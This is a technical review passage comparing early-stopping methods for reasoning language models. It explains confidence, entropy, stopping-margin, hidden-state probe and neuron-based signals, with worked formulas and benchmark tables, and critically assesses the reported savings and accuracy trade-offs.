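Stopping early can keep correct answers that the model would have abandoned, and it can also get answers from traces that would never have finished. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model found the right answer, got a different one from a second approach, and then kept rechecking both without ever giving a final answer.

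DEER's results also depend on where it prompts the model for a trial answer. With the 14-billion-parameter model, splitting traces at "Wait" gave pieces of about 126 tokens, while splitting at "Alternatively" gave pieces of about 443. Using "Alternatively" raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.6%, but reduced length by 31% instead of 43%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the longer pieces contain more complete reasoning. Longer pieces also give DEER fewer chances to stop on a wrong answer that briefly looks certain.

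Mo and colleagues measured how much of DEER's advantage comes from confidence and how much from these natural breaks. They looked for the largest saving that cost no more than one percentage point of accuracy:

| Signal | Checkpoints on a regular schedule | Checkpoints at breaks in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Both changes help, but confidence helps more.

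A model can still be highly confident in a wrong answer, and some models are especially prone to this. The notes to the method's public code, *DEER* (2025), describe the Qwen3 models as over-confident and list two changes made for them. The first replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the n probabilities, so an improbable token lowers the score more. The second requires the model to generate the end-of-thinking token by itself after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* found that, on MATH-500, the second condition alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone.

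Averaging can also hide an uncertain but important token in a long answer. Suppose a line of code has 20 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 100% to 19 of them but only 50% to the one that decides whether the program works. The ordinary average is 0.975 and the geometric mean is about 0.966, both above DEER's usual threshold. Yang and colleagues saw this dilution in programming tasks, where much of the text follows fixed patterns, and proposed checking only the key tokens. With a threshold of 0.97, DEER still shortened reasoning by 62.7% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. On the harder BigCodeBench, it shortened reasoning by 67.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

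### Entropy and the first token of an answer

Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, uses the whole probability distribution at each position, while confidence uses only the probability of the most likely token. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a model gives four options, A to D, a probability of 0.25 each, each contributes 0.5 to the sum and the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If A has a probability of 0.94 and the others have 0.02 each, A contributes about 0.084 and each of the others about 0.113, so the entropy is about 0.42 bits, whether or not A is correct.

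Entropy can distinguish between cases with equal confidence. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If A has 0.5 and the rest is divided equally among B, C and D, the entropy is 1.79 bits. The model has narrowed the choice to two options in the first case but not in the second.

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a rule that averages entropy over the tokens of a trial answer and stops the reasoning when the average is low enough. Certaindex instead calculates entropy over the answers from several separate traces. If six traces out of eight give one answer and two give another, the entropy is 0.81 bits, compared with 3 bits if all eight differ. Certaindex converts the 0.81 bits to a score of (3 − 0.81)/3, or 0.73, where 1 means complete agreement.

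EAT, short for entropy after the end-of-thinking token, inserts that token into the reasoning and measures the entropy of the model's prediction for only the next token. Each measurement takes about as much computation as generating one more token of reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that this entropy usually starts high, falls, and levels off at about the point where further reasoning stops improving accuracy.

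The stopping rule looks for this levelling off. It keeps a running mean M and a running variance V, and updates both after each new reading E:

M ← (1 − α)M + αE

V ← (1 − α)V + α(E − M)²

The setting α controls how quickly old readings lose influence. At 0.2, the value Wang and colleagues recommend, the rule depends mainly on the last five or so readings. Both values start at zero, so the method corrects V to account for the small number of early readings. It stops the trace when the corrected variance falls below a threshold. For example, readings of 0.11, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.10 would give a low variance, while readings of 1.5, 0.3, 1.1 and 0.2 would give a high one.

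The rule checks whether entropy is steady, whatever its level, so in principle it could stop a model that was steadily undecided between two answers. Wang and colleagues mostly saw the opposite problem on GPQA-Diamond, where entropy often never settled on questions the model could not solve, and the model used its whole token budget.

On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than a fixed token cap that gave the same accuracy, so these figures are not directly comparable with savings relative to a full trace. The AIME results come from only 15 questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the savings were 9% for multiple-choice questions and 11% for open-ended ones, but Wang and colleagues counted only questions that the model eventually solved. A real system could not identify those questions in advance.

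The entropy can come from a different model than the one doing the reasoning. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model should stop. They also stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small model running on their own hardware. This is useful because companies often hide their models' token probabilities, but the method still needs the text of the reasoning. On the first of three AIME questions in the Claude test, stopping early cut the time from about 95 seconds to 35.

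The first token gives the method little information when the rest of the answer matters more. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, 109, 112 and 119 all begin with the same token. Entropy at that token could be close to zero while the probability was still split among the three numbers. Wang and colleagues give code as their main example of this limitation, since the first token of a program gives almost no indication of whether the program will work.

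### The margin between stopping and continuing

A model has some tendency to end its reasoning even when it continues. Liu and Wang noticed that the end-of-thinking token was often among the ten most probable tokens at the end of a sentence, but that models tended to prefer words such as "wait" or "but". Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, use the size of that preference as a signal. At the end of each sentence, their method compares the probability of the end-of-thinking token, p(end), with that of the most probable alternative, p(next). It stops when

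log [p(next) / p(end)] ≤ τ

The method uses the natural logarithm and usually sets the threshold τ to 0.1, so it stops when the best alternative is at most about 10% more probable than ending. If the best alternative has probability 0.30 and ending has 0.28, the margin is 0.07 and the trace stops. If the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, the margin is 1.10 and the trace continues.

The ratio of the two probabilities is a better signal than their difference because both probabilities can be small when the model has many plausible ways to continue. In the second example, they differ by only 0.02, but continuing is three times as likely as stopping. Song and colleagues tested both versions on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Using the difference lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 47.0%, while using the ratio lowered it to 62.6%.

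They also prove that the rule is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus to the end-of-thinking token's score at the end of every sentence and then choosing the token with the highest score. ThinkBrake thus makes the model slightly more willing to stop, without checking any answer. This makes it very cheap, since the model has already computed both probabilities. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and two science benchmarks, the results were:

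| Model | Accuracy after full reasoning | Accuracy with ThinkBrake | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 13.5% |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking had the two largest savings and the only two clear losses of accuracy. It lost about 10 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AIME 2025, even though Song and colleagues had chosen the threshold using that model on other mathematics problems. For the other four models, accuracy barely changed and the savings were between 8% and 19%.

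The margin measures how likely the model is to stop, which depends on its training as well as its progress on the question. The same margin can therefore mean different things in two models. Phi-4-Reasoning, for example, needed a threshold of 2.5, at which the method stops even if continuing is 12 times as likely as stopping.

### How confidence changes over time

A single confidence score cannot show whether a model is making progress, because low confidence may come just before a breakthrough or persist for thousands of tokens. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks confidence along whole traces. Qwen3-4B's confidence usually rose early and stayed high when it solved an AIME problem, but tended to fluctuate when it failed. Its incorrect traces averaged more than 25,000 tokens, compared with about 12,000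 for correct ones.

Confidence eventually rose in traces with wrong answers too, so it separated right from wrong better near the beginning than near the end. The paper's method, CoDE-Stop, accounts for this with two stopping rules. The first stops reasoning when confidence passes a threshold that starts near 0.9 and rises over the first two checkpoints, so later answers need higher confidence. The second stops it when evidence of unproductive reasoning has built up.

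To measure that evidence, CoDE-Stop takes a trial answer at each "Wait" and calculates its confidence, cᵢ. It marks a checkpoint as unstable if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

The left-hand side is the value confidence would reach next if it kept changing at the same rate. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the projected value is 0.50 and the checkpoint counts as unstable. If confidence instead rises from 0.50 to the same 0.65, the projected value is 0.80 and the checkpoint does not count as unstable.

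CoDE-Stop adds up the unstable checkpoints, giving each a weight of

log(Tₖ / Tᵢ) + 1

where Tᵢ is the token position of the unstable checkpoint and Tₖ is the current position. At 8,000 tokens, an unstable checkpoint at 1,000 tokens has a weight of about 3.1, while one at the current position has a weight of 1. Early instability thus counts for more, and its weight keeps growing as the trace gets longer.

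Much of this score's effect comes from length. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to always sum to one, the method saved almost nothing. But length doesn't explain the whole effect, because CoDE-Stop still did better than a version of DEER with a fixed cutoff at 40 checkpoints.

The paper reports a reduction of 25% to 50% in token use. That range averages the percentage savings on four benchmarks. Comparing average token counts directly, with the trial answers included, gives savings of 19% to 43%:

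| Model | Accuracy after full reasoning | Accuracy with CoDE-Stop | Tokens with full reasoning | Total tokens with CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 76.9% | 8,344 | 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 78.1% | 7,532 | 4,287 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 63.3% | 7,514 | 5,848 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2% | 71.3% | 5,729 | 4,622 |

The largest token saving again came with the largest loss of accuracy, with Qwen3-14B falling 11 points on GPQA-Diamond, from 65.2% to 54.2%. DEER also reduced accuracy on all four models, by 1.0 to 3.7 points on average, whereas Yang and colleagues report gains. Confidence appears to be more useful than agreement, but these results do not support the idea that it generally saves tokens without reducing accuracy.

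### What repeated questioning costs

Trial answers can use more tokens than they save. Hosseini and colleagues also tested Think or Not, a method that estimates entropy by generating several possible answers at each checkpoint. It cut Qwen3-4B's reasoning from 8,344 tokens to 6,595, but the trial answers brought the total to 11,668. DEER checks less often and generates one short answer each time. It cut the reasoning to 6,176 tokens, and its trial answers added only 118.

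Requesting trial answers on a regular schedule can also use many tokens. In Mo and colleagues' tests, asking for up to 32 tokens of answer after every 64 tokens of reasoning reduced the saving by four to seven percentage points. Asking less often would use fewer tokens, but none of the agreement rules would have met the three standards even if the trial answers had used no tokens at all.

Sampling several answers at the same checkpoint shows how much the model's answer varies. Wang and colleagues found that this worked well only with at least 16 samples, and generating them took more tokens than the reasoning itself. In their setup, even a single trial answer took more than 50 times as long as an EAT reading. On MATH-500, EAT performed about as well as a confidence score based on five answer tokens.

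The problem is worse for programming tasks because their trial answers are long. Yang and colleagues reduce the delay by having the model write the trial answer while it continues reasoning. Their conference poster for *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* reports that this increases speed further, although every trial answer that DEER discards still takes computation to generate.

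## Signals from hidden states

Reading a hidden state doesn't require generating extra text, but the state is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. A probe learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers tend to go with a correct answer. Its score can then serve as a stopping signal.

### How to build a probe

Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, describe a typical procedure:

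1. A model writes complete traces for a few thousand mathematics problems with known answers.
2. Software finds every "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" in the traces and treats each one as a checkpoint.
3. At each checkpoint, the software cuts the trace and asks the model for its final answer. It labels the prefix 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The software also saves the hidden states at that checkpoint from two middle layers and the last layer.
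5. The probe learns to predict the labels from the hidden states.
6. The researchers test the probe on new questions.

The procedure needs forced answers only for training. Afterwards, the model can reason without interruption until the probe's score is high enough to stop.

The simplest kind of probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

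p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. p is 50% when w·h + b is 0, 88% when it is 2, and 12% when it is −2. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels as closely as possible. LYNX adds one layer before this step.

Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged but ruin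 the calibration, so calibration has to be measured separately.

A probe must be tested on questions that are not in its training data, because it can learn to recognise individual questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes how this inflated the results of earlier work on the same model. Each question had produced several examples, and a random split put some of them in the training data and others in the test data. In a second error, a probe that compared pairs of answers had learned to favour whichever came first, and the better answer always came first in the test. Kirin now splits the data by question and scores each pair in both orders.

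### Checking an intermediate answer

Reasoning models often write down an answer partway through a trace and then go back to check it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues used these intermediate answers as checkpoints, so they did not need to force the model to answer. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found each answer and marked it right or wrong. The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of the passage containing the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes for six models on three sets of mathematics problems and on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

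The probes generally ranked right answers above wrong ones, more reliably in mathematics than in logic. The paper reports an AUROC above 0.7 in every case, although one of its tables shows 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on KnowLogic. The highest AUROC, above 0.9, comes from a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but that test had only 25 questions. In many cases a plain logistic regression was enough.

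The paper measures calibration with expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers with similar scores, finding the gap between each group's average score and its share of right answers, and averaging the gaps. An error of 0.05 means the scores are off by five percentage points on average. Across all models and question sets, the error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, and on GSM8K it never exceeded 0.05.

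Because the scores are this close to real probabilities, a simple threshold works as a stopping rule. On MATH, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right 88.6% of the time after full reasoning. Stopping at the first intermediate answer with a score above 0.9 kept the same accuracy and saved 19% of the tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. Always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy at a token count where the probe gave 87.4%. These figures come from trying several thresholds on the test questions, so a threshold chosen beforehand might do slightly worse.

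Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training. This probe predicted correctness much less well than one trained on the reasoning model built from the same base. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal, but the instruct model's solutions were short, and this difference in the text could also explain some of the gap.

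### How early the signal appears

A model's hidden states contain some information about whether an answer will be correct before the model writes it. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe at different points in the passage leading up to each intermediate answer. Its accuracy peaked at 79%, and was 14% lower a tenth of the way through the passage. About 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best.

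David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the signal much earlier in the reasoning. Qwen3-8B attempted 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, and a logistic regression predicted from the first few reasoning tokens whether the final answer would be right. After only four tokens, its AUROC was 0.84. Token entropy and trace length together never exceeded 0.59.

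Four tokens cover only a phrase like "Okay, so I", so this early signal probably reflects the question more than any reasoning. Qwen3-8B got 85.1% of the easy problems right and 32.1% of the hard ones. A predictor given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Within each group, where this shortcut is less useful, the probe's AUROC after four tokens fell to 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. It rose to 0.84 and 0.76 after 32 tokens, which suggests that the first lines of reasoning add some information.

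Another problem is that many of the answers labeled wrong may simply have been unfinished. David limited each response to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit, while about 620 answers were wrong in total. The probe may therefore have learned partly to predict whether the model would finish within the limit. Kirin found the same problem on GSM8K, where raising the limit from 224 to 448 tokens increased the share of answers counted as correct from 60.6% to 94.2%.

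David's AUROC declined at later checkpoints because the model finished easy problems early, leaving mostly hard problems that it got wrong. Within the easy and hard groups, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant, so the overall decline doesn't mean that the signal faded.

An early forecast also has limited use in deciding when to stop, because a model that will eventually be right may still need thousands of tokens to reach the answer.

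### Choosing what the probe predicts

Probes designed for stopping have different training targets. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, tested three, and Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, chose another:

| Work | Hidden states the probe reads | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Three layers, at "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" | Whether an answer given now would be right |
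| Wu and colleagues | Last layer, averaged over each step | Whether an answer given now would be right; whether it would match the final answer; or whether the current step offers an answer but adds nothing new |
| Nagle and colleagues | Last layer, at every token | Whether the model's final answer has already appeared, right or wrong |

The choice of what the probe predicts matters most for questions the model cannot solve. A perfect correctness probe would give a low score throughout such a trace, so the model would keep reasoning without benefit. A probe that predicts the model's own final answer can stop the reasoning once that answer is settled, even if it is wrong. Training this probe also requires no answer key, because the label comes from the finished trace.

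Wu and colleagues found that the correctness probe was overconfident, which they attribute to the unsolvable problems among their test questions. The probe that predicted agreement with the final answer was better calibrated and worked better on new kinds of questions. It saved the most tokens on long traces that ended in a wrong answer. On 50 test questions similar to the training questions, the probes saved up to 60% of reasoning tokens with little effect on accuracy.

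In one example from Wu and colleagues, a model first reached the right answer to a number problem in step 38 of 48, and the estimated chance that this was also its final answer rose from 34% to 72%. The estimate fell to 48% when the model started to check its work, then rose to 98.5% when it reached the same answer again in step 41.

Training TERMINATOR requires the exact position where the final answer first appears in each reasoning trace. Simple text matching often picked the wrong place, so Nagle and colleagues had another reasoning model find it. Their probe, which contains a copy of the last layer of the model it monitors, predicts at every token whether the answer has appeared. The method stops the trace when most of the last ten predictions are positive. The median difference between the predicted and labelled positions was seven tokens. Across four models and four sets of mathematics,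 science and programming questions, the method shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SPECEXIT*, criticise earlier stopping methods for the overhead of their checks. With TERMINATOR's extra layer, Qwen3-8B generated tokens about 11% more slowly, but the average time per MATH-500 problem still fell from 32.7 seconds to 14.1.

Nagle and colleagues also looked for simpler signs that the answer had appeared. Averaged over 3,200 traces, token confidence jumped where the final answer first appeared, but in a single trace the jump was hard to distinguish from other fluctuations. "Hmm" and "okay" were more common before the answer and "another" was more common after it, but these were also tendencies across many complete traces.

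LYNX, which predicts correctness, gave mixed results. With its confidence setting at 95%, the results were:

| Questions | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy, full → LYNX | Tokens saved | QwQ-32B: accuracy, full → LYNX | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.0% → 78.8% | 39.5% | 95.2% → 93.7% | 25.6% |
| MATH-500 | 68.0% → 76.2% | 35.5% | 91.0% → 90.8% | 22.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% → 62.5% | 25.6% | 90.0% → 82.5% | 26.2% |
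| AIME 2024 | 23.3% → 23.3% | 3.2% | 70.0% → 63.3% | 19.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.5% → 40.4% | 10.7% | 84.6% → 84.9% | 24.6% |

The small model gained accuracy on three of the five sets. Its gain on MATH-500 was 8.2 points, a relative increase of 12% that the paper's summary wrongly gives as 12 points. Some of the gain probably comes from traces that would otherwise have reached the 13,000-token limit without an answer. The larger model lost accuracy on four sets, with the biggest losses on AMC (three problems out of 40) and AIME (two out of 30).

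Akgül and colleagues set the threshold with split conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled checkpoints to limit how often a chosen kind of error occurs. In one example, QwQ's smaller counterpart was asked how many bolts of fibre a robe needs. LYNX did not stop at "Hmm" because the score there, 0.84, was too low to rule out a wrong answer. It stopped at the next "Wait", where the score was close to 1, and the response took 258 tokens instead of 1,105.

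Under the rule in this example, a 95% setting should cause a stop at no more than 5% of the checkpoints where an answer would be wrong, as long as the new questions resemble the calibration questions. The paper states a stronger guarantee, that at least 95% of early stops will give a right answer, but this does not follow. Its printed formula also conflicts with its results, since the formula would make the method stop sooner at higher confidence settings. The risk of stopping too soon also accumulates across the checkpoints in a trace. If 20 checkpoints are premature and each has an independent 5% chance of triggering a stop, the chance of stopping too soon is 64%.

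### Neurons and attention

Other methods use internal signals without training a probe on labelled answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NEAT*, look for individual neurons that make the end-of-thinking token more likely. A neuron here is a unit inside a layer that computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to it. The importance of neuron v is

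log p(end | with v) − log p(end | without v)

where p(end) is the probability of the end-of-thinking token. NEAT keeps the neurons that score highly across many traces and are most active near the end. While the model reasons, NEAT compares their activations with the average pattern at natural endings. A close match stops the trace, and a weaker match only blocks words such as "wait".

Liu and colleagues compared NEAT with DEER and with CGRS, a method that blocks such words when a trial answer has high confidence. Each cell below gives average accuracy and tokens saved on three sets of mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond:

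| Model | Full reasoning | NEAT | CGRS | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.2% | 71.7%, 22.0% | 71.3%, 28.7% | 69.6%, 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 66.1%, 23.3% | 64.7%, 14.8% | 61.8%, 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 75.6%, 23.0% | 75.8%, 29.5% | 68.2%, 41.7% |

NEAT produced steady savings and kept accuracy on all three models. CGRS saved more on the two Qwen models while keeping similar accuracy, so NEAT's clearest advantage is on the Llama model. Because NEAT both stops traces and blocks words, these results do not show how much of the saving comes from the neurons' stopping signal. That signal resembles ThinkBrake's margin, since both measure how close the model is to ending its reasoning, whether or not the answer is right.

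Attention offers another signal. For each new token, a model gives different weights to the earlier tokens, and the entropy of these weights measures how widely they are spread. *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes ASAG, a method that uses attention to decide how generation should proceed. According to a summary on the site Paper Notes, ASAG combines attention entropy with the model's confidence at points where the reasoning changes direction. It can then end the trace, adjust the token probabilities, break out of an unproductive stretch or let the model continue. The summary gives a 3.2% gain in accuracy and nearly 40% fewer tokens for Qwen3-8B. As with NEAT, these figures combine the effects of stopping and of changing the trace.

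### What a probe may have learned

A high AUROC can reflect the progress of the reasoning or something simpler, such as how easy the question is. Kirin's study tests several of these explanations. The main model is Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions are synthetic logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

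In an earlier version of the study, the probe read the hidden states just before the final-answer line. Kirin later found that 56% of the responses in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. A test on GSM8K also leaked information about the label, because it cut each response at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. In the new version, the probe reads the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excludes responses in which a detector finds an answer by that point.

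On 412 new responses, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence had 0.515, barely better than chance. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions to test whether difficulty could explain the gap. This time the baseline included six facts about each question, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
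| Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| Hidden states, token confidence and question facts | 0.734 |

Simple facts about the question predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did. These facts included which option was correct, so a real system could not use this exact baseline. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero.

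Comparing two responses to the same question holds difficulty constant. In 73 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. So the probe picked up something about the individual response.

But that information was also in the text. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens ranked the right response higher in 75% of the pairs. Timing seems to explain part of the probe's result. Over a larger group of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong response would give its answer first, but only 52% otherwise. The probe may mostly detect responses that are about to settle on a wrong answer too quickly.

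The within-question result did not clearly replicate. The probe ranked the right response higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals include chance. The positive results therefore come from one version of one small model on one kind of puzzle. A probe doesn't need a looped model to work, though, since Kirin also found that hidden states in an ordinary 40-layer model could help rank finished answers.

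Probe scores helped identify which answers to trust. When Kirin accepted only the 70% of responses with the highest probe scores, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% using length and token confidence. This test used the probe that reads almost the whole response. The text it reads may already contain the conclusion, but that doesn't matter when deciding whether to trust an answer. The probe that reads only 48 tokens added no measurable benefit once four complete responses were available to compare.

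None of Kirin's attempts to improve the answers themselves succeeded:

- Steering: adding a direction to the hidden states changed the output, but seven ways of choosing the direction gave no consistent gain in accuracy.
- Branching: continuing from slightly altered states found a right answer in 61% of cases, while drawing the same number of ordinary samples found one in 75%. This test had only four tasks.
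- Extra loops: giving more passes through the layers to questions that the probe rated as hard did no better than choosing those questions at random.
- Light training: teaching the model to respond to one direction gave no clear benefit and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points.

These tests were small and used steering directions from older probes, but their results fit a known limitation of probes. A probe can use any pattern that correlates with right answers, even one that does nothing to produce them. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, where moving the needle does not fill the tank. This limitation matters less for stopping a trace, which does not require the signal to cause anything.

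### Reading named dimensions of reasoning

A correctness probe gives a single score without showing what it is based on. In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead describe each hidden state with J64, a set of 64 readings, most of which have understandable names such as caution, arithmetic or constraint. They start from the Jacobian lens, a technique that links directions in the hidden state to words the model could later write. They then merge similar directions into 64 groups, without using information about which answers were right, and name the groups afterwards.

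The readings reflect more than nearby words. In 99.6% of cases where a dimension's reading was unusually high, none of its associated words appeared within eight tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, one combination of readings rose with the model's effort setting, which controls how long it reasons. Another combination barely changed with effort but correlated with problem difficulty at 0.41 to 0.46. This correlation was lower, at 0.28 to 0.35, on problems not used to select the combination. The readings could therefore differ between a long trace caused by a high effort setting and one caused by a hard problem.

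J64 also helped distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem. At low effort, adding J64 to a predictor based on the words in the complete trace raised its AUROC from 0.584 to 0.718. At high effort, the AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.827. The word-based predictor ignored word order, so a better text-based predictor might close some of the gap.

Chen and colleagues report that J64 does not predict the outcome before the model commits to an answer. This seems to conflict with the early signals that David and Kirin found. Much of David's signal could come from problem difficulty, which comparing within a single problem would rule out. Kirin's 74% result holds within a single problem, but it comes from a different model and task, and from a probe trained specifically to predict correctness. It is still unclear whether hidden states contain much early information about the outcome beyond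 problem difficulty.

During reasoning, a separate predictor trained on J64 readings can identify attempts that are going badly. Every 256 tokens, it estimates the risk of failure, sₜ, and a running total accumulates the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − κ)

Here κ is the median risk score, so the total grows only when the risk stays above the median. When the total crosses a threshold, software abandons the attempt and starts a new one. With gpt-oss-20b at high effort, this raised accuracy from 56.8% to 62.2% but used 1.42 times as many tokens as a single attempt. When Chen and colleagues swapped the risk scores between attempts at the same problem, accuracy was only 57.8% with about the same number of tokens, so most of the gain came from identifying the right attempts to abandon.

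Many generation systems do not save hidden states, so reading them afterwards means running the trace through the model again. Chen and colleagues found a method that takes less compute for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. They estimated the J64 readings using only records of which experts the model used. In gpt-oss-20b, these estimates kept 95% to 100% of J64's gain in predicting correctness.

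Kirin's steering changed the model's output, but not in the intended direction. Changing which experts a model used had more predictable effects. When Chen and colleagues favoured experts linked to splitting a problem into cases, the model produced long lists of numbered cases and accuracy fell from 38.1% to zero. An equally strong change to unrelated experts lowered accuracy just as much but did not produce the lists, so the experts' link to case-splitting predicted the form of the failure. Suppressing another group of experts, overactive in failed traces, shortened responses by about 46 tokens, and on one geometry problem the model replaced numerical guesses with an exact derivation.

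### Whether probes work on other tasks and models

A probe trained on one kind of question may work badly on another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the calibration error in brackets:

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
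| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, the probe trained on logic questions ranked answers about as well as one trained on AIME itself, which had an AUROC of 0.80. But the logic probe's scores were off by 31 percentage points on average, so a stopping rule with a fixed threshold would stop far too early or too late. Developers may need to recalibrate the threshold for a new task even when they can keep the probe.

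The stopping methods have similar limits. The savings that Wu and colleagues measured fell from as much as 60% on familiar questions to at most 20% on AIME, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. On MATH-500, the probe did no better than a fixed token cap. Nagle and colleagues trained TERMINATOR only on programming traces and found that it kept 96% of the reasoning on GPQA. LYNX transferred better. With a probe trained only on mathematics and a looser confidence setting of 70%, QwQ-32B used 61.4% fewer tokens on CommonsenseQA, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. But those questions may need little reasoning, since DEER also saved 39% there without losing accuracy.

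J64 transferred well within competition mathematics. Chen and colleagues trained a predictor on one benchmark and used it unchanged on three others to choose one trace out of 64 for each problem. Average accuracy with gpt-oss-20b was 62.5%, against 57.5% for a random choice. Taking the most common answer among all 64 traces gave 71.7%. On GPQA's science questions, J64 also beat a random choice, but the predictor had been trained on other GPQA questions.

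Moving a probe to another model is harder because the same position in a hidden state can mean different things in different models. Akgül and colleagues train a new probe for each model, and Chen and colleagues build a new set of 64 dimensions for each. Closely related models are an exception. Kirin trained probes to rank finished answers on Ouro-RLTT and used them unchanged on two sibling models, where they came within 0.028 of the accuracy of probes trained on those models. Kirin also used ranking probes to predict which of the model's own answers were correct, but they did no better than chance in a test on 16 questions.

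## Signals from the wording and structure of the trace

People outside the company that runs a model often cannot read its hidden states or token probabilities, or interrupt its reasoning to get a trial answer. The text of the reasoning trace is then the only evidence they have, if they can see it. Some signals in the text come from hesitation and repetition, and others from visible mistakes.

### What "wait" can mean

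Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes, including a 15-minute stop. A model working out the arrival time might write this (invented) trace:

1. 9:40 plus 2 hours 35 minutes is 12:15.
2. Adding the stop gives 12:30.
3. Wait, the journey time already includes the stop, so it is 12:15.
4. Wait, let me check. 9:40 plus 2 hours is 11:40, and 35 minutes more is 12:15.

The "wait" in line 3 introduces a correction, while the one in line 4 introduces a check that changes nothing, so the model could have stopped after line 3 and given the same answer with fewer tokens. Software that only counts the word can't distinguish these two uses.

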